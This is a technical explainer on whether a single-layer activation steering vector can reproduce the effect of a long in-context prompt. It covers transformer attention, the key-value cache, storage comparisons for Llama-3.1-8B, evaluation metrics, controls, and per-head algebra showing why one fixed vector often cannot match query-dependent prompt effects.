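# Activation steering and in-context learning: can steering one layer reproduce the effect of a long prompt?

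## What a prompt stores in a model and what a steering vector changes

In-context learning and activation steering both change what a language model does without retraining it. For in-context learning, someone puts worked examples, instructions or other material into the prompt, which changes the model's answers but not its weights, the numbers fixed by training. Activation steering directly edits the model's internal numbers as it runs, usually by adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, at one stage of the calculation. In an early demonstration, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023, *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*) subtracted a model's internal state on the word "Hate" from its state on the word "Love". When they added the difference while the model processed the words "I hate you because", the model continued with a declaration of love.

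Besides shifting a model's output from hate to love, a long prompt can define a new labelling scheme or give a page of instructions that apply differently to different questions. Whether a steering vector at one layer can reproduce these effects depends on what the prompt and the vector each change inside the model. They act on the same network but change different parts of its computation.

### One token's path through a small transformer

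Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each next token from the ones before it. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) uses a short translation prompt as its standard case: "hello->bonjour", "thank you->merci", and then "goodbye->" with the answer left open. In the example here, a small transformer with four layers reads this prompt. We follow the last arrow, the token from which the model has to predict the French for "goodbye".

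The model first looks up a vector for the arrow, its embedding. This is the arrow's hidden state before layer 1. Each layer then adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream: the hidden state at any layer is the embedding plus everything that the layers so far have added, and a contribution stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a small neural network called an MLP then works on each token by itself. Write h₀ for the embedding and hₗ for the hidden state at the output of layer l. The update, as Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, set it out, is then:

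a = hₗ₋₁ + attention(hₗ₋₁ of this token and of all earlier tokens)

hₗ = a + MLP(a)

After layer 4 the model turns h₄ into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

Attention matters most here because it is the only step at which one token's state can influence another's. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head uses three weight matrices to compute a query, a key and a value vector for each token from the hidden states entering the layer. To update the arrow, a head scores every token up to and including the arrow by taking the dot product of the arrow's query with that token's key and dividing by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives a weight for how much each token contributes. For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would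 be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head uses these weights to average the tokens' values, and a further matrix converts the result to the size of the hidden state before the model adds it in.

No token can attend to a later one, so once the model has processed a token, later tokens can't change its hidden states, keys or values. Software can therefore save the keys and values for reuse in a key-value cache. According to Hugging Face's *Caching*, a page in the documentation of a widely used software library, each layer has its own cache, the model appends each new token's keys and values to it, and only the newest token needs a query vector. In the example, the model reads the whole prompt in one pass (the prefill) and predicts the first token of its answer from the arrow. It then runs that token through all four layers, using the saved keys and values of every earlier token and adding the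 new token's own to each layer's cache. The model generates the rest of the answer the same way, one token at a time.

### What a prompt leaves behind

The two solved translations in the example are demonstrations, also called shots, and "goodbye" is the query. Research on in-context learning has mostly studied prompts of this form. Lampinen and colleagues argue for a much broader definition, under which any context that improves later predictions produces a kind of in-context learning. This includes instructions and role prompts, such as a prefix describing the translation as the work of a masterful translator. This report uses a broad definition because the prompts people would like to replace with steering are often instructions. Here, in-context learning means any change in behaviour that comes from examples, instructions or other text in the prompt, with the weights unchanged.

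However the prompt works, its effect on later tokens has to pass through its cached keys and values, because later tokens have no other access to it. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, put this to use. They gave three models of three to four billion parameters lists of sentences with invented labels, so that "foo" might follow pleasant sentences and "bar" unpleasant ones, and measured the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other. Exchanging the two labels throughout the prompt reverses the right answer. Gao and Gao then ran the original prompt but replaced the keys and values at the label tokens, at every layer, with those from the exchanged version. The answer flipped by exactly as much as under the real exchange: 7.18 nats in Qwen3-4B, 5.55 in SmolLM3-3B and 4.92 in Llama-3.2-3B. (A difference of 2 nats is a factor of about seven in probability.)

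Gao and Gao point out that this result holds for any transformer, so we learn nothing about these three from it. The tokens after the replaced ones start from the same embeddings as in the exchanged prompt. At layer 1 they attend to the same keys and values, so they enter layer 2 in the same states, and the same reasoning applies at every later layer. Supplying the right keys and values at every layer therefore has the same effect on later tokens as supplying the whole prompt.

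Replacing entries at only some of the layers gives a partial effect, whose size depends on the model. In SmolLM3-3B, which has 36 layers, the label tokens' keys and values in nine upper layers carried 2.94 of the 5.55 nats. In Qwen3-4B, the values alone in the corresponding nine layers carried 86 per cent of the effect. When Gao and Gao kept the labels and replaced one demonstration's sentence with one of the opposite class, the effect instead ran mostly through the keys at the label token. The key at each label token thus encodes the class of the preceding sentence, and the value encodes the label. The query's final token retrieves the labels whose keys match the query's class.

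Two features of this arrangement matter for any replacement. First, a prompt adds entries to the attention calculation, which reduces the weight on the entries already there. Adding a fourth token with a score of 2 to the example above lowers the weights on the original three from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to about 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05. Second, the prompt's contribution depends on which token is reading it. Tokens with different query vectors draw different mixtures of values from the same cache, so attention recomputes the prompt's effect for each new question. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) makes the same point about storing past conversations as vectors.

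### What constant steering changes

The simplest form of steering replaces a token's hidden state h at one layer with

h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α, the strength, is a number that the user picks. Papers also call α the multiplier, coefficient or steering factor. In constant steering both v and α are the same for every token steered, whatever the token and whatever the question. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, set a pattern that many later papers follow. They made v by averaging differences between hidden states on contrasting answers, and added it at a single layer to every token after the user's prompt. In the 7-billion-parameter model the vectors worked best at layer 13 and its neighbours.

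Suppose we add αv to the final arrow at the output of layer 2 in the four-layer model. The arrow's keys and values at layers 1 and 2 don't change, because they come from its states before the addition. Its keys, values, query vectors and MLP outputs at layers 3 and 4 do change, because they come from the altered state. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) observes that a shift in the residual stream feeds into all of them at once. In general, a vector added at the output of layer l in a model with L layers changes the steered token's keys and values at the L − l layers above. Papers differ in whether they add the vector at a layer's input or output. Turner and colleagues add it at the input, so the chosen layer's keys and values change too, and the count is one higher.

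If we ignore the rescaling that most models apply to a hidden state before attention, steering shifts every steered token's key by the same amount at the first layer above the injection. That shift is α times the key matrix applied to v. Each steered token's value also shifts by a constant amount, α times the value matrix applied to v. At higher layers, the shifts differ from token to token because the softmax and the MLP are nonlinear, so their outputs depend on what else the state contains.

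The injection layer thus determines how much of the cache a vector can change. A vector added to the output of the last layer alters the prediction of the next token but changes no keys or values. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports a case close to this, in which a vector trained to improve mathematical reasoning was injected into Qwen2.5-Math-7B with only one layer left above it. The vector did not change the attention pattern in that final layer. Another vector, trained for injection after the layer's attention and just before its MLP, reached the same accuracy, so the vector did not need to act through attention to improve reasoning.

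Steering and prompting differ below the injection layer. If the text is fixed and any number of tokens are steered at the output of layer 2, every token's state at layers 1 and 2 (before the addition) is the same as without steering, because the inputs to those layers have not changed. A prompt gives later tokens new keys and values to attend to from layer 1 onward, so their states can differ starting at that layer. Steering changes the keys and values of existing tokens without adding new entries for attention to weigh.

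### How steering persists

A steering vector, like a prompt, continues to affect later tokens after someone stops adding it. The altered keys and values of a steered token stay in the cache, and each later token reads them, whether or not that token is steered too. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) describes the effect as spreading up through the remaining layers and forward into future tokens. When someone steers every token, each new token receives the vector directly and also reads the altered entries of all the steered tokens before it. The paper therefore warns that small additions can compound into too much steering.

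Steering also persists through the generated text. If the vector leads the model to choose a different next token, every layer processes that token, so its keys and values differ from those of the token it replaced at all L layers, including those below the injection. In one example, Zhu and Zhu steer only the last token of a request for drug synthesis instructions, and the model opens with "Sorry" and goes on to refuse without further steering. The steered token's altered keys and values may sustain the refusal, or the word "Sorry" may be enough, since a text that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal. Zhu and Zhu state that their behavioural experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. The same ambiguity applies to prompts, which also affect later text partly through the words the model has already generated in response.

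### Four separate choices

Reports of steering experiments often say only that the experimenters "applied" a vector, without specifying four choices that each affect what the result means.

Besides the layer, experimenters choose which tokens to steer. Constant steering can cover only the last prompt token, the whole prompt, every generated token, or all of these. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) notes that experimenters often steer all generated tokens. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), Bao, Li and colleagues instead train vectors for a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt, and explain that such vectors work mainly by editing the cache indirectly.

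It is easy to confuse when a steering vector is added with which tokens it is added to. An intervention during the prefill happens once and affects later tokens through the cache and the generated text. An intervention at every step changes each new token's activations directly. Software without a cache can blur this difference. It recomputes the whole sequence for each new token, so it must add the vector at the old positions every time to reproduce what a single intervention does in a program with a cache.

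The last choice is whether to add to a state or overwrite it. Addition keeps what the state already held, while overwriting replaces it with another state, as in experiments with task vectors, where researchers take a hidden state from the end of a prompt with demonstrations and write it into a prompt without them. Replacing h with h′ is equivalent to adding h′ − h, but that difference varies with h, so overwriting is not steering by a constant vector. Adding a vector twice also doubles the shift, whereas overwriting twice with the same state has the same effect as overwriting once. Gao and Gao call addition "steering" and replacement by a state from another prompt "handoff".

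| Method | Layers | Tokens | When | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition, Turner and colleagues | one | chosen prompt positions | once | add |
| Contrastive activation addition, Panickssery and colleagues | one | all after the user's prompt | every step | add |
| Prompt-only steering, Bao and colleagues | one | a few at each end of the prompt | once | add |
| Prefix steering, Zhu and Zhu | one | a short run from the last prompt token | first steps only | add |
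| Cache steering, Belitsky and colleagues | all, in the stored keys and values | one prompt token | once | add |
| Handoff, Gao and Gao | chosen layers | chosen prompt positions | once | overwrite |

### How much each one stores

The difference in size between a prompt's cache and a steering vector is easy to work out for a real model. Llama-3.1-8B is a mid-sized open model that Meta released in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the 8-billion-parameter version 32 layers, a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, 32 attention heads and 8 key-value heads. Each key-value head serves four attention heads, a design that Meta chose partly to shrink the cache. Dividing 4,096 by 32 gives keys and values of 128 numbers each, and *AQUA* (2025), a paper on cheaper attention, lists the same figure for the instruction-tuned version. For every token, then, the cache holds

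32 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (a key and a value) = 65,536 numbers.

A prompt of 1,000 tokens leaves about 65.5 million numbers in the model's cache. A steering vector for one layer has 4,096 numbers, 16,000 times fewer. At two bytes per number, the prompt takes up 131 megabytes and the vector 8 kilobytes. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* lists a maximum context of 128,000 tokens, and a cache for that many tokens would take up about 17 gigabytes, roughly as much as the model's weights.

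The difference in size between the cache and a steering vector doesn't rule out that one vector could reproduce the prompt's effect, because the amount of storage is a poor guide to how much of the content matters. The model computes all 65.5 million numbers in the cache from the prompt's text. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify each one, and the text of a 1,000-token prompt fits into about 2 kilobytes, a quarter of the size of the steering vector. Much of the cache may also be irrelevant to the behaviour in question. In Gao and Gao's labelling task, the class that each key records takes up a single direction in the hidden state.

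The count also overstates the vector's flexibility. A vector added at the output of layer 13 of Llama-3.1-8B changes the keys and values in 19 layers for each steered token, or 38,912 cached numbers, but those changes cannot take arbitrary values. They are all determined by one shift of 4,096 numbers and the state that was already there. The prompt's entries can hold different information at different layers and tokens, which separate attention heads then retrieve for different questions. Experiments are needed to tell whether a given behaviour requires that flexibility.

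### Why replace a prompt at all

The most common reason given for replacing a prompt with steering is that it saves computation, but this reason is weaker than it sounds. Each token that Llama-3.1-8B generates after a 1,000-token prompt has to attend to the prompt's entries in every head of every layer, which takes about 260 million multiplications. Passing the token through the weights takes roughly 8 billion, so removing the prompt saves about 3 per cent. The prefill takes more computation, but a provider who uses the same prompt for many requests can compute its cache once and keep it. Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, complains that papers call steering efficient without doing such sums, and argues that a steering prompt of 50 to 400 tokens adds almost nothing to a context of many thousands. The saving grows with the length of the prompt, and could be substantial for someone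 who wants to replace tens of thousands of tokens of demonstrations.

A prompt also takes up room in the context and has to be included each time. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* describes context as exact, but lost at the end of a session unless someone retrieves it and inserts it again. A vector takes up no context, and users can keep it between sessions and adjust its strength continuously, which is hard to do with a paragraph of instructions. They can also combine it with a prompt. Panickssery and colleagues measured the probability Llama 2 13B gave to answers that accept correction or shutdown. The average was 0.57 with no intervention, 0.79 with a system prompt asking for such answers, 0.83 with a steering vector and 0.93 with both. For answers that flatter the user, however, the prompt raised the average from 0.63 to 0.67, while the vector lowered it to 0.60.

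Many researchers are interested in replacing a prompt with a steering vector because a successful replacement would reveal how the model uses the prompt. If one vector, added at one layer, reproduced the effect of a thousand tokens of demonstrations, then that effect would amount to a single shift that is the same for every question, even though the model caches millions of numbers for the prompt. If the vector worked for some questions and failed for others, the failures would indicate where the model was still retrieving specific information from the prompt.

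## Deciding what counts as reproducing a prompt

Suppose a prompt makes a model 90 per cent likely to answer "yes" to one query and 20 per cent likely to answer "yes" to another. Replacing the prompt with a steering vector makes the model 55 per cent likely to answer "yes" to both. (The numbers for these two queries are invented, here and below.) The average is 55 per cent in either case, so comparing only averages would show a perfect match, even though the steered model doesn't match the prompted model on either query and no longer distinguishes between them.

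Matching an average is also easy. If the average rises gradually from below 55 per cent to above it as we increase the steering strength, some strength in between gives exactly 55. We can usually fit one measured number by adjusting one other number, so a match is weak evidence that the vector does what the prompt did. Stronger evidence requires agreement on something harder to match.

### Levels of agreement

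| Level | What has to agree | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| One attention head | The head's output for one token, with all other states held fixed | Nothing about other heads or layers |
| Hidden states | Each token's state along the same response | Equal probabilities, if the final-layer states agree |
| Next-token probabilities | The whole distribution after each token | Equal behaviour rates and accuracy, if this holds for every possible response |
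| Behaviour rate | The share of responses that show a behaviour | Nothing about single queries or hidden states |
| Accuracy on unseen queries | The share of correct answers | Nothing about which answers are correct |

At the narrowest level, that of a single attention head, Zhu and Zhu prove that changing one existing token can, under certain conditions, produce the same output as adding a prompt token. They do not address equivalence of the full model, which is a much broader claim because a model such as Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads.

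Agreement in the final layer is a much stronger criterion. A model computes its next-token probabilities only from the latest token's final-layer state. If the prompted and steered models have the same final-layer state after every token, whatever text they are continuing, they also have the same next-token probabilities. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so both models then produce each response equally often and have the same behaviour rates and accuracy scores.

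This argument doesn't work for lower layers. If the states agree at layer 13, they can still separate at layer 14, because the prompted model's tokens still attend to the prompt's keys and values, which the steered model doesn't have. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) points out that steering at a single layer can truly replicate a prompt only if the prompt contributes nothing in the layers above. The steered state might therefore have to differ from the prompted state at the steered layer in order to come close to it at the last layer.

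Two steering vectors can also have the same effect on the output without producing the same hidden states. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that many different vectors at a middle layer can do this. For small changes, a matrix describes how the hidden state affects the logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Adding a direction that this matrix maps to zero changes the steering vector but not the logits. In their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two vectors for positive sentiment, extracted by different methods, had a cosine similarity of −0.54, so they pointed in largely opposite directions. Yet a classifier's scores for the resulting texts differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The scores could also be similar because neither vector had much effect, but in either case we can infer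 little from them about the hidden states.

Ordinary steering can't be expected to match a prompt's hidden states exactly. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that adding a difference-in-means vector at every token almost surely produces states that no prompt produces. Only finitely many prompts fit into a model's context, so they produce only finitely many states, and a steered state almost surely matches none of them. Even a vector built to match a prompted state at one token almost surely fails to do so at the next. The theorem doesn't limit how close a steered state can come to a prompted one, and closeness is what matters in practice.

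Mishra and colleagues also compared states and behaviour directly, by giving Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct up to 64 demonstrations of a behaviour that a steering vector induced. With 32 or more, the model began to behave like the steered one, but its hidden states were further from the steered states than with no demonstrations. Any long prefix moves the states somewhat, so the distance alone doesn't prove that the two methods work differently, but it does mean we can't infer similar states from similar behaviour.

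### Comparing states and probabilities on one response

Once the prompted and steered models choose different words, their hidden states belong to different tokens, and comparing them token by token means little. Teacher forcing avoids this by using the same text in every condition. The tester lets the prompted model write a response, then feeds that response back to the model under three conditions: after the prompt and the query, after the query alone, and after the query with steering applied.

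For each response token at a given layer, this gives a prompted state h_P, an unprompted state h₀ and a steered state h_S. The prompt-induced shift is h_P − h₀. The relative error is the distance that remains after steering, divided by the length of that shift:

relative error = ‖h_P − h_S‖ / ‖h_P − h₀‖

A relative error of 0 means an exact match, and 1 means that the steered state is no closer to the prompted state than an unsteered one would be. Suppose the prompt shifts the state by (3, 4), which has length 5. Steering by (3, 0) leaves a distance of 4, so the error is 4/5, or 0.8. Steering by (6, 8) has the right direction but twice the right length, and its error is 1, the same as without steering. Heyman and Vandeputte, who use this measure, find that the error of single-layer methods exceeds 1 at the injection layer and falls below 1 at higher layers, so a relative error means little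 unless the tester also reports the layer where it was measured.

Relative error counts every direction in the hidden state equally, including those that hardly affect the output. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the outputs themselves. If p(v) is the probability that the prompted model gives to token v, and q(v) the probability that the steered model gives it, then

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) ln[p(v) / q(v)]

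where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The result is in nats, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The tester averages it over the tokens of the response. The order of p and q matters. With the prompted model first, the sum weights each token by how likely the prompted model was to choose it, and the penalty is heavy when steering nearly rules out a token that the prompted model often picks. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) uses the same direction to analyse how well one constant vector can fit a target model.

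Suppose that without the prompt, the model in our example says "yes" to each query with a probability of 30 per cent:

| Condition | "Yes", query 1 | "Yes", query 2 | KL from prompted, query 1 | KL from prompted, query 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 90% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Unprompted | 30% | 30% | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| Steered | 55% | 55% | 0.29 | 0.26 |

Steering lowers the mean divergence from 0.41 to 0.28 nats, but it makes the divergence on query 2 ten times larger than it is without steering. A tester should therefore look at the spread across queries as well as the mean.

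It is also hard to tell from a KL figure how many answers changed. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 19 models with 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies under teacher forcing, and counted how often the most likely token changed. An average KL of 0.01 nats corresponded to changes in about 1.3 to 5.7 per cent of tokens, depending on the model and the text. Total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between p(v) and q(v), predicted the changes better, and the share of changed tokens was typically 1.05 times its value. That ratio may not hold for steering, because compression widened the gap between the two leading tokens about as often as it narrowed it, whereas a steering vector is meant to push the gap one way. In our example the total variation is 0.35 on each query, and the more likely answer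 changes on one query out of two. Counting the changed tokens directly is therefore safer.

### Letting the model write freely

Teacher forcing makes steering look better than it is, because every token follows text that the prompted model wrote. When the steered model writes on its own, each token follows its own earlier tokens, including any that differ from the prompted model's. If its most likely token differs from the prompted model's at 2 per cent of positions, and the differences are independent, the chance that it reproduces a 100-token response exactly is about 13 per cent. Many of the other responses may be just as good, so the tester also has to let the model write freely and measure what it wrote.

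The first step is to choose the target behaviour and, ideally, measure it in more than one format. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from multiple-choice questions in which the letters A, B and C stood for "taboo", "normal" and "expected". They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. In one reassignment, the vectors still raised the score of the old target letter relative to its rival by 3.00, while the score for the intended meaning changed by −0.33. A tester who used only the original letters would have concluded that the vectors represented social norms. Multiple-choice scores and free generation also led to different conclusions in some of their tests.

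Coherence needs a separate score because a strong vector can produce the behaviour in text that barely makes sense. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), mean coherence was 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting, and relevance to the topic fell to nearly half. Heyman and Vandeputte adjust the steering strength until coherence reaches a set level, then compare the behaviour. When they allowed coherence to fall to 80, an ordinary difference-in-means vector in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 49.8 out of 100 for the target traits. At the prompted model's level of coherence, the vector scored 30.2 and the prompt scored 95.7.

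The last measurement covers abilities unrelated to the prompt, such as arithmetic when the model is steered toward politeness. Evaluations often test these abilities too little. According to *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), AxBench, a benchmark with 500 steering targets, checks for side effects only through instruction following and fluency. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that nearly all evaluations stop after one conversational turn.

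A steered model's coherence and unrelated abilities should be compared with those of the prompted model, because prompts also have side effects. In Heyman and Vandeputte's tests of formatting instructions, adding the instruction lowered Phi-3-mini's coherence score from 92.4 to 84.6. A vector that produced the format without this loss would be more useful, but it would reproduce the prompt's effects less faithfully.

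### Controls

Every measurement needs a baseline run with no prompt and no steering. Without it, nobody can tell how much the prompt changed the model's behaviour, or whether the model would have behaved that way anyway.

A random vector of equal length tests whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. This test is weak because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to the steering vector, and two vectors of equal length can disturb the output by very different amounts. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) instead scales each vector until it causes the same KL divergence on neutral text, between 0.09 and 0.11 nats. At that scale, its vector against sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user) shifted Qwen3-14B's preference between two answers by 4.23 logits. None of 320 random directions shifted it as much, but one in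 twenty shifted it by at least 2.35 logits, more than half the steering vector's effect.

Luo and colleagues also tried a harder control. They rebuilt the vector 320 times, each time randomly swapping the positive and negative examples within pairs. Four of these vectors beat the original, too many to meet the 1 per cent threshold they had set in advance. But all four had cosine similarities above 0.8 with the original, so the control had partly recreated the vector being tested.

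A steering vector reproduces a prompt well if the states it produces are as close to the prompt's as those produced by a differently worded prompt with the same meaning. Heyman and Vandeputte measure the relative error between the states produced by several instructions that ask for the same trait. The states differ, even though users would treat the instructions as interchangeable. For a prompt made of demonstrations, a second set of demonstrations of the same task could serve as the comparison.

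The tester must also choose the layer, the tokens to steer and the steering strength using data kept out of the final test. Trying ten strengths on the test queries and reporting the best one favours steering, because some of its advantage will be luck. Gao and colleagues fix all these settings before they test any new answer format. Luo and colleagues go further and set the strength from the neutral text alone, without looking at behaviour scores.

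### The recovered fraction

It is convenient to have one number for how much of the prompt's effect steering achieves. The recovered fraction is

(steered − unprompted) / (prompted − unprompted)

where each term is a score such as accuracy, a behaviour rate or the log-likelihood of a fixed response. Zero means no gain over the unprompted model, and 1 means the same score as with the prompt. If accuracy is 40 per cent without the prompt, 80 with it and 70 with steering, the recovered fraction is 0.75.

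The recovered fraction depends on which score we use. In our example, both methods raise the average rate of "yes" from 30 to 55 per cent, so the recovered fraction is 1. Calculated separately for the two queries, it is 0.42 and −2.5. If the correct answers are "yes" and then "no", and the model gives whichever answer is more likely, the prompted model gets both right. The unprompted model answers "no" twice and the steered model answers "yes" twice, so each gets one right, and the recovered fraction for accuracy is zero.

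Two models with equal accuracy can get different questions right. If each answers 80 per cent correctly, they may differ in correctness on as many as 40 per cent of the questions. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), a study of compressed models, therefore counts "flips", the answers that change from correct to incorrect or the reverse. The same count works for comparing a prompted model with a steered one.

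The recovered fraction is meaningless when the prompt has little effect, because the denominator is then close to zero. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested a way of replaying the effect of demonstrations throughout a model. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, Llama-3.2-3B scored 26.26 per cent without demonstrations, 24.24 with them and 22.73 with the replay. The formula gives a recovered fraction of 1.75, even though the replay scored lowest. The demonstrations had changed the score by only four questions, well within chance variation. In such cases, only the three scores are worth reporting.

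## Calculating what a prompt does at each layer

Some short algebra on a single attention head largely shows why the prompt-induced shift differs from one token to the next, and whether a fixed vector could replace it. Measuring the shift under teacher forcing does not show either.

### The effect on one attention head

For a token that attends to the prompt, such as the last token of a query, an attention head gives each token i that it can attend to a weight of exp(sᵢ)/Z, where sᵢ is token i's score and Z is the sum of exp(s) over all those tokens. The head's output, u, is the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors.

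Xiong and colleagues divide these tokens into the context, which is the text whose effect we want to replace, and everything else. Let Z' be the sum of exp(s) over the tokens outside the context. If we mask the context from the head, each remaining token's weight becomes exp(sᵢ)/Z', and we call the head's resulting output u'.

When we remove the mask, the remaining tokens keep their scores, so each of their weights is Z'/Z times what it was before. Together they contribute w u', where w = Z'/Z is the share of attention left on them. The context contributes the weighted sum of its own values, b. Therefore

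u = w u' + b

The earlier example had three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, then added a fourth with a score of 2. If the fourth token is the context, Z' is 11.1 and Z is 18.5, so w is 0.60 and b is 0.40 times the fourth token's value.

The identity is exact for every input and every attention pattern. Both w and b depend on the token being processed, because the attention scores depend on its query vector. If the query closely matches the context's keys, w is small and the output comes mostly from the context's value vectors. If it matches none of them, w stays near 1 and b near zero.

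We can also write b as (1 − w)c, where c is the average of the context's values, weighted by the attention each receives. The shift caused by reading the context is then

u − u' = (1 − w)(c − u')

The context moves the head's output a fraction 1 − w of the way from u' to c.

A layer multiplies each head's shift by that head's part of the output matrix, then adds the results. Xiong and colleagues show that this is equivalent to scaling each head's part of the output matrix by that head's w, then adding one vector computed from all the b's. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in a layer, so this requires 32 scaling factors and one vector of 4,096 numbers for each token at each layer.

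Masking the context in one head differs from deleting the prompt. By layer 10, for example, the other query tokens have already attended to the prompt at nine layers. Their keys and values carry its influence, and u' is computed from those values. The identity therefore isolates the effect of the head's direct attention to the prompt at its own layer. The vector u' equals the head's output without the prompt only at layer 1, and only if the model's attention depends on the distance between tokens, as in the Llama family, and not on their absolute positions.

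### Two queries that need different shifts

Suppose a head's output has only two entries, and the last tokens of two queries read the same prompt:

| | u' | w | b | u | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | (1, 0) | 0.4 | (0, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.6) |
| Query 2 | (0, 1) | 0.9 | (0, 0.1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

No single added vector produces both shifts. The average of the two, (−0.3, 0.3), gives query 1 half the shift it needs and moves query 2 away from an output that was already correct.

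Query 2 doesn't move because its output without the prompt was already (0, 1), which equals c, the average that both queries retrieve from the prompt. Query 1 gives the prompt 60 per cent of its attention and query 2 only 10 per cent, but this difference doesn't explain the result. If query 2 also had a w of 0.4 and a b of (0, 0.6), its shift would still be zero. Similarly, a prompt that asks for formal language changes little in an answer that would have been formal anyway, whereas a constant vector applies the same push to every answer.

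### When one fixed vector would be exact

A fixed vector exactly reproduces the prompt's effect on one head if (1 − w)(c − u') is the same for every token that attends to the prompt. That holds when w, c and u' are all constant, which is most plausible at a token that plays the same role in every query, such as the arrow in the translation prompt. It also holds if u' is close to zero and b is constant, because the shift is then b. Not every head has to meet this condition, because the hidden state receives only the sum of the heads, so variation in one can cancel variation in another.

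How close a layer comes to this condition is easy to calculate. Write dᵢ for the shift at token i and d̄ for the mean shift. The best fixed vector, in the sense of the smallest average squared error, is d̄, and

average of |dᵢ − d̄|² = average of |dᵢ|² − |d̄|²

The ratio of |d̄|² to the average of |dᵢ|² is thus the share of the shift that a fixed vector can capture. It is 1 if the shift is the same for every query. For the two queries above, it is 0.18/0.36, or one half.

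Xiong and colleagues measured how much w and b vary in practice. They gave four models, with three to eight billion parameters each, 32 different queries, each preceded by the same demonstrations. The tasks were translation, reversing a sequence and school mathematics. At 81 per cent of the combinations of layer, head and token position, the standard deviation of w was less than a tenth of its mean. At 92 per cent of them, the b vectors had an average cosine similarity above 0.9.

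These figures support a fixed vector less than they appear to, because cosine similarity ignores length and a head with constant w and b still produces a shift that varies with u'. The few unstable places may also matter most. On one task, estimating w and b from 32 queries instead of 8 hardly changed the stability figures but raised the accuracy of the replay from 19.5 to 28.1 per cent.

In one test, Xiong and colleagues replaced the whole operation with a constant shift for each head, fitted as the mean of u − u'. They applied it in every layer of Qwen3-4B at the tokens that are identical in all queries, such as "Output:". Accuracy was zero on all five word and sequence tasks, including one that only required copying letters in capitals. With w restored, accuracy on that task reached 100 per cent. Another method in the same comparison scored 94.5 per cent on it by adding one vector at one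 layer, so a fixed vector can work for this task. The constant shifts may have failed because small errors built up when they acted on every head of every layer at once.

Adding demonstrations also lowers w, because each one adds to Z but not to Z'. If every demonstration had the same sum of exponentials as all the text outside the context, w would be 0.5 with one demonstration, 0.11 with eight and 0.015 with 64. As w approaches zero, u approaches c. If c is the same for every query, the exact replacement for such a head is to overwrite its output with c. Adding a constant can't do this, because it leaves u' in place. Real scores do not grow so evenly, but Xiong and colleagues attribute the unstable results they got when extracting w and b from long prompts to a shrinking w.

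### Why a match at one layer can be lost at the next

Even if every token of the query and the response leaves layer l in its prompted state, the prompt's keys and values are still missing at layer l + 1. The tokens' scores for one another are correct, so a head in the steered model outputs u', while the same head in the prompted model outputs w u' + b. These outputs again differ by (1 − w)(c − u'). With the numbers for query 1, the steered head outputs (1, 0) and the prompted head outputs (0.4, 0.6).

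The match lasts only if c equals u' in the heads above, or if the heads' shifts cancel. Softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so w is always below 1, but it can be close enough to 1 that the difference is harmless. Steering at a single layer is therefore most likely to work when the layers above it use little further information from the prompt. Otherwise, one has to correct the states again at each layer, or find a vector that accounts for everything the upper heads would have retrieved, which depends on the query.

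Steering only the last token of the query makes the problem worse. The other tokens then keep the keys and values they would have without the prompt at every layer, so even the u' at the last token is wrong.

### The match that always works

If the vector may differ for every token and every query, steering can reproduce any prompt at all. Let h_P be a token's final-layer state with the prompt and h₀ its state without it. Adding h_P − h₀ at the output of the last layer gives

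h₀ + (h_P − h₀) = h_P

and the next-token probabilities are those of the prompted model. No layer remains above to undo the match. Once the model has chosen a token, we calculate a new difference for the next one and continue until the response is complete. This works equally well for a one-line instruction and for a whole book.

It is no use as a replacement for the prompt, because finding h_P requires running the model with the prompt at every step. It is also uninformative, because the argument uses no property of the prompt or the model. So whether steering can reproduce a prompt is only an interesting question for a vector calculated in advance from one set of queries and reused unchanged on others.

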